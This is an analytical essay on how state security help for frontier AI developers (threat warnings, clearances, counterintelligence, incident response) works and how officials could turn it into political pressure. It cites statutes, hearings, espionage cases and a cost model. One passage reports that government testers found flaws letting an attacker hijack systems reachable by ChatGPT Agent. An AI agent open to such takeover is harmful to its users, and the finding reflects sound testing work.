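# Government security help for AI developers as a tool of political pressure

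## What security help can a state give an AI developer, and why would a developer want it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to spy on them, and a state can counter spies in ways that no company can. It can provide security help by warning a developer of threats, vetting its staff, helping it find spies and sending specialists after a break-in. Some people who work on AI governance propose offering this help as an incentive to developers that accept common safety commitments. Whether officials could also use it to pressure a firm politically depends first on what the help consists of and how badly the firm needs it.

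### Four kinds of help

A threat warning is a notice from a government agency that someone is targeting a particular firm or a whole sector, with or without classified detail. In the United States, these warnings come from the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In the United Kingdom, they come from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5. Specific warnings are much more useful than general ones. A security team learns little from a notice that Chinese hackers are interested in AI companies, but if it gets the address of a server those hackers use, it can search its logs for that address right away. Agencies may withhold such details because they could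 expose sources or methods, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University acknowledged in a post urging the government to share more. CSET argued that agencies could still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities.

Vetting means checking people, and its most formal version is the clearance. A personnel clearance is an official decision that a person may see classified information. A facility clearance is an official decision that a company may hold it or do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does most of this work in the United States, and United Kingdom Security Vetting checks individuals in Britain. An agency cannot include classified detail in a warning to a security chief who lacks a clearance. Clearances have limited reach in this industry, though, because the United States grants them,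 with rare exceptions, only to its own citizens, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. For those employees, vetting would have to mean something lighter, such as an agency checking their names against its own files.

Counterintelligence support is help in finding and stopping foreign spies who target a firm. An agency might brief staff on how spies approach potential recruits, look into a contact that an employee found odd, or open an investigation using legal powers a company lacks, such as search warrants and surveillance. The FBI leads this work in the United States and MI5 in the United Kingdom.

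After a breach, incident response specialists help a firm find out how the intruder got in, shut the intruder out and trace where the stolen material went. CISA and the FBI share this work in America. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helps the victim and the National Crime Agency pursues criminal suspects.

Some of this work already extends to AI. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021 and has held exercises on AI incidents. CSET would like it extended to frontier developers. At a House subcommittee hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, the chairman, Andy Ogles, described CISA as the lead civilian agency for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also said the subcommittee would watch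 how CISA carried out a new executive order that directed the government to design a voluntary framework for early access to frontier models. Agencies want to see the models and the attack data that companies collect, and companies want to learn what agencies know about the attackers.

### What the developers fear

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was a Google software engineer who downloaded files on the company's AI infrastructure, including chip designs and software for training advanced models, and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this while secretly working with Chinese technology firms and launching his own start-up, according to trial evidence described in Fox News' *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage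 is the graver offence under American law because it requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

Ding had a badge and a password, and a firewall does little to stop someone the company has let in. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed the case in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. He said Ding took more than 2,000 pages, and he asked what government and industry had changed as a result. He wanted companies to watch for undisclosed affiliations as well as unusual downloads. Downloads leave a trace on the employer's own systems, but a private arrangement with a company in China may not, and an intelligence agency has a better chance of learning about it than the employer does.

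The more recent case at OpenAI is weaker evidence, at least so far. On 13 October 2026 prosecutors announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, accusing him of planting a recording device behind a television in a conference room. OpenAI often used the room for confidential meetings about government work, commercial relationships and product plans, according to the court complaint as reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", the Journal reported, and pointed out that the charge rests only on a federal recording statute. Prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or of acting for a foreign state.

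Officials' statements about the case went beyond the charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that it showed the lengths to which people would go to overtake American AI or stay close behind it. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, used the arrest to call the protection of AI secrets one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Both may be right about the motive. Until a court has heard evidence on it, the case shows that a person with a badge could have bugged a sensitive room, which is enough to worry a security team, but not who, if anyone, would have listened.

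The stories about spies who befriend or seduce staff need similar care. In one, a stranger with a child chats with an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. This is a scenario from OpenAI's security training, which the Journal learned of from people familiar with the sessions. The training also warns about "honey pots", agents who offer sex or romance to get close to a target. It illustrates them with the tale of an American diplomat in Russia whose hotel room was visited by a blonde with champagne, then a redhead, then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received comparable warnings. These warnings reflect what the companies expect, but do not document an attempt on any named employee.

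At least one state has recruited a spy inside a Silicon Valley company. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Twitter's user data was valuable to one government for one purpose, but many governments would like to have the material that AI developers hold.

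Distillation requires no insider. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and so acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without copying any files. According to Feith, the White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this to American systems on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. China has repeatedly denied stealing American intellectual property. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that same month against measures aimed at distillation alone, since some of them could hurt American companies' competitiveness or draw resources away from other threats. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse of their models.

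### How far the companies can defend themselves

Developers most want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for weights, each defined by the strongest attacker a company could be expected to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 covers organised cybercrime groups and insiders. A company at level 4 could withstand the routine operations of the most capable state intelligence services, and a company at level 5 could withstand their top-priority operations.

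In its post, CSET described the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which would put their developers below level 4. Protecting a model is especially hard when many untrusted users have access to it, and CSET judged that even developing the option of securing some weights against states could take years. It suggested that a joint effort by several agencies might be needed to make the highest levels achievable, with the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation exploring the options.

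AI developers do a good deal to protect themselves. OpenAI tells employees to leave clothing with its logo at the office, to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has compromised the cleaners. Developers can also buy expertise, including by hiring former intelligence officers. But the industry is hiring thousands of people, and engineers often move between rivals. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that companies usually verify a person's identity at the start and then trust what the person does, so they can miss a threat that develops later.

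Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, made a blunter case for state help to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. He said American firms were up against "the largest intelligence apparatus in the world", and that Washington was treating a national security matter as a problem of corporate compliance. He argued that if a foreign military were operating on American soil, nobody would ask companies to pay for their own defence. The comparison is strained, since companies pay for locks and guards against many sorts of criminal, and a firm worth a trillion dollars can afford good ones. His argument is stronger for intelligence than for funding, because a company can't buy access to what the NSA has intercepted.

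### The July 2026 hearing

The House Intelligence Committee heard much the same complaint on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on how threats had changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Former officials told members that American agencies had not kept up with efforts to steal AI technology. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the gap began after 2001, when counterterrorism drew away people who would otherwise have tracked Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms.

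The old arrangements also fit badly because private companies now drive most AI development, which leaves the government less able to understand or shape it, according to IANS's (2026) summary of evidence from Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. *25 Years After 9/11*, Seth Jones's written testimony, described Chinese cyber operations against companies and universities as a way to skip the slow early stages of research. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, had opened the hearing by calling for stronger public-private partnerships in counterintelligence. He also wanted "rigorous oversight, appropriate safeguards" for any loosening of the barriers between intelligence and law enforcement, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

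The administration's record is mixed. It has described the threat as grave and directed national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI from foreign threats, which is consistent with Patel's remark about priorities. According to Defense One, however, the White House had by that summer created no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one in its orders on quantum technology, which task the FBI and the intelligence agencies with protecting that research from spies.

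### Help as a reward for joining

That gap makes the idea of a reward attractive. A safety coalition is a group of AI developers that have agreed to common safety commitments, such as letting outsiders test their models or delaying a release until certain safeguards are in place. These commitments take time and money. A developer that stays out avoids that burden and may even gain an advantage, since it can release its models while members are still testing theirs. Appeals to responsibility may not persuade that developer to join, so the people who design such agreements look for a benefit that only members receive, which economists call a club good.

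Security help is a good way to press developers to join the coalition because they want it, they cannot buy the most valuable parts elsewhere, and an agency can give it to one firm and not another. It also protects the coalition, because members who slow down for safety have more to lose if a rival state steals their weights and continues development. Under the proposal, agencies would offer warnings, vetting, counterintelligence support and incident response only to members.

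Feith's testimony called for something close to this, a "security compact" in which the government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and quick coordination after an incident, while the labs would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and response. But he did not reserve the help for members of a coalition, and his standards concern security more than the safety of the models. He wanted the government to offer younger companies help once their technology crossed "identifiable thresholds" of strategic importance, with stronger duties only for those that later received classified information or sensitive contracts.

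Membership in an industry association could also come to affect which companies get information. CSET's post suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that then had six leading AI companies as members, could pass information among them and act as a point of contact for national security agencies. CSET meant this to save effort, but if agencies came to rely on the Forum, a company outside it would hear less, even if nobody had decided to exclude it.

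Security help gives outsiders a reason to join only if they really go without it until they do. The stronger this incentive is, the greater the security risk it creates, because a spy who finds the members well defended can target a less protected outsider instead, and a stolen model is just as useful to the thief whichever company trained it.

If officials can freely decide which developers qualify for help, they can give warnings and vetting to firms that please them and withhold both from firms that criticise them. A developer that knows this may avoid criticising the government, or give way to it on matters unrelated to security, even before officials have refused it any help.

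## How much freedom do officials have in choosing whom to help?

American officials can refuse most kinds of security help without giving a reason, and a refused firm usually has nowhere to appeal. Congress explicitly gave CISA's director this freedom. The FBI has a policy of warning victims but keeps much of that policy secret. Defence contractors qualify for help by meeting published criteria, but a firm can meet them only after some part of the government has decided to work with it.

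### CISA's free hand

Section 659 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* covers most of CISA's dealings with private companies. Under it, the agency runs a centre that shares warnings, gives technical advice and sends out incident response teams. Subsection (g) leaves all of this to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion". A copy of the U.S. Code's *National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center* provision updated on 23 September 2026 has the same wording. Under the same subsection, helping one entity creates no right to similar help for another, so a developer that the agency turned away could not base a claim on the help CISA gave a rival.

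CISA also signs agreements with companies to exchange threat indicators, such as hackers' server addresses. It has to post a standard agreement online, but the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, may refuse to sign with a firm "for any reason" and may end an existing agreement just as freely. Congress gave national security and breaches of the agreement as examples, but neither is required.

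The director and the secretary are both political appointees whom the president can dismiss. In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. Palantir sells AI software to the government and works with some of the firms that might ask CISA for help. Nothing suggests that LoSapio would use the post to favour anyone, but the law would not require him to explain a choice that looked like favouritism.

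A firm that is refused help might have a slightly better case under section 655 of the U.S. Code, *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, in which Congress wrote that the director "shall" provide warnings and crisis support, on request, to private entities that run critical information systems. The "unreviewable" clause applies only to help under section 659, so a lawyer could argue that section 655 creates a real duty. That argument would be hard to win, because the same sentence of section 655 begins with "as appropriate", and it is unclear whether the computers on which a developer trains its models count as critical information systems. Even the part of the U.S. Code on declared "significant incidents", the gravest category, describes what the government offers as "voluntary assistance".

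Congress had a sensible reason to leave CISA this much discretion. The agency has a limited number of specialists, and a hospital network and a water utility may ask for help on the same night as an AI company. If every company it turned away could sue, judges would decide where the teams went. Congress did instruct CISA to set priorities by level of risk "to the extent practicable" and to measure how well its response teams perform. Firms can't enforce these instructions, but they would make it awkward for CISA to explain why it had sent a team to a minor breach at a friendly company and ignored a serious one at a critic.

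One duty towards individual companies has a deadline. If CISA finds a vulnerable system connected to critical infrastructure and cannot tell who owns it, it can subpoena information identifying the owner. It must then tell the owner about the flaw within seven days. The duty applies to technical weaknesses and would not help a developer that had unknowingly hired a spy.

### Warnings from the FBI

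By default, the FBI is supposed to warn victims of hacking. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, sued for the bureau's notification procedures and obtained a copy. According to EPIC (2019), agents were to notify a victim "even when it may interfere with another investigation or (intelligence) operation". But outsiders can't tell when this rule applies, because the bureau blacked out the passages on how agents decide whether to notify, who can approve a delay and how soon a notice must go out.

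The records also led to an Associated Press investigation, which found that the FBI had not followed the procedures during the Russian hacking of 2016. The FBI had warned only a fraction of the American targets and had failed to tell some US officials that hackers had got into their email accounts.

The Justice Department inspector general's 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* traces the practice of notifying victims of cyberattacks to an executive order, a presidential directive and the Attorney General's guidelines on assisting victims. In Executive Order 13636, President Obama instructed agencies to produce unclassified reports on threats to specific companies and get them to those companies quickly. All three documents come from the executive branch, so a later administration can rewrite them without asking Congress.

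Auditors found that FBI agents often took too long to notify victims of cyberattacks. In one case they took nine months to tell a company about a breach, according to Nextgov's *The FBI Takes Too Long to Alert Victims of Cyberattacks* (2019). A notice that late may be almost useless, since companies often delete the network logs that would show what the intruder did. The Hill's *DOJ watchdog* reports that the FBI sent letters to victims of ordinary cybercrime but not to victims in cases linked to national security, many of whom never learned of their rights under Justice Department guidelines. An AI developer hacked by a foreign state would probably fall into this second group. The audit is seven years old and the FBI was already replacing its notification software at the time, so its practice may have improved. The auditors blamed slow procedures and poor records and did not accuse agents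 of favouritism, but records that poor would make it easy to hide a deliberate decision not to notify a company.

Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people of threats of murder, serious injury or kidnapping, but this duty does not cover the theft of secrets. When officials warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them for espionage, they usually do so in a defensive briefing, but no published rule entitles an executive to one.

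American intelligence officials concluded that a Chinese businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the AI industry, was passing information to Beijing, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by suspected Chinese spy*. Officials briefed Trump about a year before the story came out, but apparently nobody warned Huang. They reportedly believed that he was unaware of her suspected activities, and no evidence shows that he knowingly took part in an intelligence operation. The Times linked the administration's failure to act against the suspected operation to its reluctance to disrupt Nvidia's chip sales or trade talks with China, though its precise reasoning remains unclear. Officials may also have kept quiet because warning Huang might have revealed the surveillance.

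If the Times is right about the motive, trade policy affected a security decision. That should worry friendly firms as well, because Huang was on good terms with Trump rather than a critic. Huang also had no way to object, because a person who never receives a warning does not know that officials considered one.

Officials were more forthcoming later. Huang left his post in November after the relationship became public, and 11 days later Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back. The board said it had guidance from senior levels of the US government that his return posed no national security risk, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*. In the same month Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNN that the United States was still looking into the businesswoman and her company, The Straits Times' *US probing alleged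 Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO* reports. The assurance may well have been correct, but officials have published no test for giving one, and a firm that had fallen out with the White House could not count on the same reply.

### Help that comes with defence work

A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors it and shows that the company needs access to classified information for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks the company against published conditions. These cover its record of lawful conduct, whether a foreign owner could control it, and whether its senior managers can obtain clearances themselves.

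Those conditions leave officials fairly little discretion, so the important choice is whether to sponsor a developer. An agency that does not want to work with a developer can decline to sponsor an application instead of rejecting one, which leaves the developer with no rejection to appeal. Individuals are better protected, because a contractor's employee who is refused a personnel clearance receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

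Besides access to documents, a cleared company gets help from DCSA's counterintelligence staff, who brief it on current threats and follow up its reports of suspicious approaches. They also use those reports to work out how foreign services operate. According to DCSA (2026), résumés were the most common method in the attempts that companies reported (28 per cent), and email was the main channel (32 per cent). These findings would be useful to a fast-growing AI developer. The main ones are public, but a cleared company can also discuss a particular applicant with an agent who has seen similar cases elsewhere.

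The NSA's services for defence contractors include threat intelligence, scans for weak points in systems exposed to the internet, and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious addresses. A company qualifies if it has a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to non-public Pentagon information. It does not need a facility clearance. This is the closest thing to an eligibility rule in the American system, and it is easy to check, but it does not help a developer that has no military customers.

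Military investigators work with companies too. In Brading's *Inside OSI's fight against global tech transfer*, an account from the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations, an agent in Palo Alto describes working in coffee shops, on college campuses and in office buildings to counter adversaries who use venture capital to gain access to technology. This kind of contact depends on where agents choose to spend their time.

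Investigators and companies disagree about how much government security help is worth. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026), military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call the help "often one-sided". The executives presumably mean that companies hand over more than they get back. Investigators can fairly answer that they cannot describe an open case to a firm whose own staff may be suspects, and that a company's report may be useful even if nobody can tell the company why.

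The complaint affects how much leverage the government has. If the help is of little use, a firm loses little when officials withdraw it. But a firm that believes it must keep reporting to stay on good terms with them may already be under some pressure, however useful the help is.

#### What a barred firm would lose

If the Pentagon bars a developer from defence work, the effect on its security help depends on how wide the bar is. A ban on all federal contracts would end the developer's eligibility for a facility clearance, because the published conditions exclude companies barred from government contracts. A supply-chain risk designation, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, is usually narrower and keeps the supplier's products out of some government work. It does not cancel a clearance by itself, but if it ends the contracts that required classified access,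 the company no longer needs the clearance and DCSA can terminate it.

The company's employees would then lose the access they held through it, and the company would lose its regular contact with DCSA. The NSA's services would end once the last qualifying contract or subcontract did. An official could therefore cut off a good deal of security help through a procurement decision alone.

The firm would keep any help that does not depend on defence work. The FBI could still warn it, and CISA could still send a team. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor personnel clearances for people who work at critical infrastructure companies, even without a defence contract. But officials have discretion over all of this help, so the firm would give up help that has a published eligibility test and rely more on help that has none.

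| Help | Who decides | Test | Reasons for refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA warnings, advice and incident response | CISA's director | "Sole and unreviewable discretion", with priorities set by risk where practicable | None required | None in the statute |
| CISA agreement to exchange threat data | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director | Public standard terms, but refusal "for any reason" | None required | None in the statute |
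| FBI notice of a breach | FBI | Policy favours notice; the rules on delay are secret | None; the firm may never know | None |
| Defensive briefing | FBI and intelligence agencies | No published test | None; the firm may never know | None |
| NSA services | NSA | Defence contract, or access to non-public Pentagon information | The firm can check the test itself | The firm has to win defence work first |
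| Facility clearance | A sponsor, then DCSA | Need for classified access, plus published conditions | A sponsor need not explain why it did not apply | None against the lack of a sponsor |
| Personnel clearance for a contractor's employee | DCSA | Published government-wide guidelines | Written reasons | Hearing before an administrative judge |

### What developers get for opening their models

Frontier developers also have voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI's predecessor signed the first agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and the government planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

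CAISI's testing can give developers valuable feedback. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the systems that the agent had access to. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. However, CAISI's testers do not look for spies among a developer's employees, and CAISI does not run a counterintelligence service. A testing agreement may give a developer a friendly contact in Washington, but it does not entitle the developer to a warning from the FBI or the NSA.

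An executive order issued in 2026 went further by providing for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity information and a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. A developer that takes part shows the government an unreleased product, which is among the most sensitive things it owns, but the help it gets in return depends on what agencies choose to put into the clearinghouse. Executive orders also usually end with a clause saying that they create no enforceable right or benefit, and a president can revoke them at any time. A firm that shared its models and then stopped receiving information from the clearinghouse would probably have no legal claim.

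Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Technology companies were meanwhile proposing ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. Secrecy about defences is reasonable because publishing them would help attackers, but it also prevents firms that aren't included from finding out what the others have received or showing that officials treated them worse.

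On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It somewhat resembles the safety coalition that some people want to reward with security help. But if agencies helped only its signatories, the White House could influence who got help by choosing whom to invite.

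### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Clayton, who leads it, became director of national intelligence in August, having previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

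The White House has not released a detailed account of the Force's work, so most of what is known comes from press reports of its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

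The Force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, and to consider whether AI developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

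The heads of these offices control much of what a developer wants or fears. The director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that track espionage and sets government-wide policy on personnel clearances. The FTC can investigate a company and demand its records. Michael's office strongly influences which AI the military adopts, and Hegseth runs the department that awards the contracts. The Force is also to coordinate with the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

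There is a good argument for bringing the five offices together. Witnesses at the July hearing complained that agencies had fallen behind on AI espionage, and a developer that suspects a spy should not have to work out which one to call. Coordination might also get warnings to firms faster. A chairman who cared about fairness could ask why an agency had helped one developer and ignored another.

But separate agencies are also a safeguard. An official who wanted to punish a critic through security help, contracts and an investigation would ordinarily need the cooperation of several agencies, each with its own head, lawyers and legal purpose. Any of them could refuse, and Congress made the FTC a commission to give it some distance from the White House. When the agencies' leaders meet in one group that reports to the president, one conversation could be enough to secure that cooperation. The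 group also changes how a developer would weigh a request for a favour from Clayton, because the developer would know that he sat on the same body as the officials in charge of investigations and military technology, even if he had never mentioned either.

Clayton's public conduct so far offers some reassurance. In two television interviews on 22 November, he discussed the Justice Department's Nvidia-related investigation and chip export policy, and The Straits Times quotes him as wanting to "let that investigation play out". He has also said that he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Press reports of the charter describe a body that studies and recommends but cannot itself grant or refuse help. There is no public evidence that it has interfered in a decision about a particular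 firm.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by authorisation from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise. Because Congress did not write the Force's charter, the president can also expand or change its role by announcement.

A duty to report breaches would give the government much more information about developers' weaknesses. It could also protect developers, since an agency that learned of an attack on one company could warn the rest. But under the charter, as reported, the Force would examine only what companies must tell the government. Unless it also recommends a duty to warn companies, developers would have to report their breaches to officials who could still choose which companies to help.

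## How does the power to help become pressure on a firm?

Officials can pressure a developer without refusing a request. The pressure can come through warnings, clearances, favours that officials ask for alongside the help, and the developer's own caution.

### Four routes

Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign service is approaching AI engineers through recruiters who use false names. That afternoon, an agent calls the security chief of one company and shares the names. Three weeks later, a second company gets a bulletin saying that some job offers may not be genuine. The FBI has a record of warning both companies and has not refused the second any help, but only the first can search its email for the names.

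Some AI firms may get more warnings than others for reasons that aren't political, since agents tend to call people they know. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. But because ordinary contacts already make warnings unequal, an official who deliberately warned some firms and not others would have a ready excuse.

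Delaying clearances is a slower way to apply pressure. When a developer's cleared security chief leaves, an agency cannot give classified details to the successor until she has a clearance too. If her application takes fourteen months and a rival's takes four, then for most of that time the agency can truthfully say it has nobody at the company to talk to. Revoking a clearance has the same effect immediately, but the agency would have to give written reasons and a hearing. A delay requires neither, and clearances are often slow anyway, so a long wait proves little.

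Officials can also tie help to a concession that has nothing to do with security. For example, an agency might offer to send a counterintelligence team in the same week that someone from another office asks the company to drop a lawsuit, support a bill or relax its limits on military use of its models. Neither official needs to mention the other. Officials are more likely to hint at a bargain than to state it, because an explicit one would leave a witness and perhaps an email.

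An episode from 2026 suggests that a request from an official can be enough to put pressure on a firm. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first. Security is a respectable reason for the request, but the companies had to choose between holding back their models and risking the White House's displeasure, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays Politico. Anthropic appears to have complied, and neither account mentions a penalty for refusing.

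The other episode involved the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers told the NSA and CAISI they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break some encryption, and that the administration asked the labs to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. He also writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the handling of the encryption problem was smart. The case for the pause is strong, because China might steal the work and use it to read other countries' secrets. But a developer may need the NSA's threat intelligence while the NSA is examining its next model, which gives the developer a reason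 to be agreeable on other subjects. The companies and the government kept all this quiet for months, so nobody outside would have known if one of the requests had been improper.

The last route is self-censorship, which can happen without any official applying pressure. For example, a developer's policy team might draft a criticism of a new rule, then soften or drop it after the security chief mentions that the company is waiting for an FBI briefing. Developers can also learn this caution from other industries. In 2025, several large law firms settled with the White House rather than face the penalties it had imposed on their competitors.

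There is some evidence that one developer, Anthropic, expects political punishment. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The consequences reported in the press do not include losing government warnings about security threats. Companies write risk disclosures like this one partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* notes that warnings about changes in government policy are routine, though it found Anthropic's broader than most.

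Anthropic also said it expected to keep speaking out, so believing in the threat did not silence it. But Anthropic is only one company, and its public identity rests on its views about safety. A company that had decided to keep quiet would be unlikely to tell its investors.

### Why nobody notices a missing warning

When officials punish a company openly, they usually issue a signed, dated order or letter giving reasons, which the company can publish or challenge in court. A company that receives no threat warning has no such document. It can't tell whether the agency knew of no threat, the agency kept quiet to protect a source, or an official chose not to warn a company he disliked.

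Counting warnings is a weak way for a developer to detect that an official is withholding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives a developer four specific warnings in an average year and that they arrive at random. A fairly treated developer would still get two or fewer in about one year in four. If an official halved the developer's warnings, it would take about three years before a shortfall that large had less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance. This estimate also assumes that the developer knows four is normal and that foreign spies stay equally interested in it.

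Comparing notes with rivals might be a better way for a company to tell whether officials are withholding warnings, but some warnings are classified, and one company may receive more than another because it is a more attractive target. Any proof would be in the agency's own files, and it may come out only if the company later catches the spy and an investigator asks who knew. It took a newspaper investigation to reveal that officials had apparently not warned Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

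A delayed warning is almost as hard to prove, since the FBI has often been late without meaning to be.

### What criticism might cost

The numbers in this example are invented. The theft of its model weights would cost a developer $5 billion. The chance of theft is 10 per cent a year without government help and 6 per cent with it, so the help is worth 4 per cent of $5 billion, or $200 million a year. Private substitutes can provide half of that protection, so a developer that lost the government's help would face a risk of 8 per cent and be $100 million a year worse off.

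Suppose a developer receives government security help worth $100 million a year, and its managers think that publicly criticising the government would carry a 20 per cent chance of losing it. Criticism then has an expected cost of $20 million a year. If officials visibly punish a rival and the managers raise their estimate to 60 per cent, the expected cost rises to $60 million. If five developers with the same help at stake react this way, punishing one company adds $200 million a year to their combined expected cost of criticism, although officials have done nothing to any of the five.

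The calculation can be written as:

cost of criticism = added chance of losing the help × (value of the help − what substitutes replace)

The pressure on a firm depends on how much criticism raises its chance of losing the help. If managers think they have a 15 per cent chance of losing it even if they say nothing, perhaps because agencies are disorganised, and a 20 per cent chance if they criticise, then criticism adds only five percentage points, an expected cost of $5 million. Officials who seem arbitrary therefore have less influence over what companies say than officials whose reasons everyone can guess.

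Twenty million dollars a year is very little to a company like Anthropic, whose share sale could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint. Such a company would not drop its opposition to a rule that would cost it billions. But much public criticism earns a company almost nothing. Executives who sign an open letter or testify about a badly drafted bill mostly benefit other people, so a small cost may be enough to stop them. So this kind of leverage probably works best on the criticism that is most useful to the public.

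Under the formula, officials have leverage only if the firm depends on their help, has few substitutes for it, believes the threat, and knows what displeased them. Because the formula multiplies these conditions, the leverage is weak if any one of them is nearly absent.

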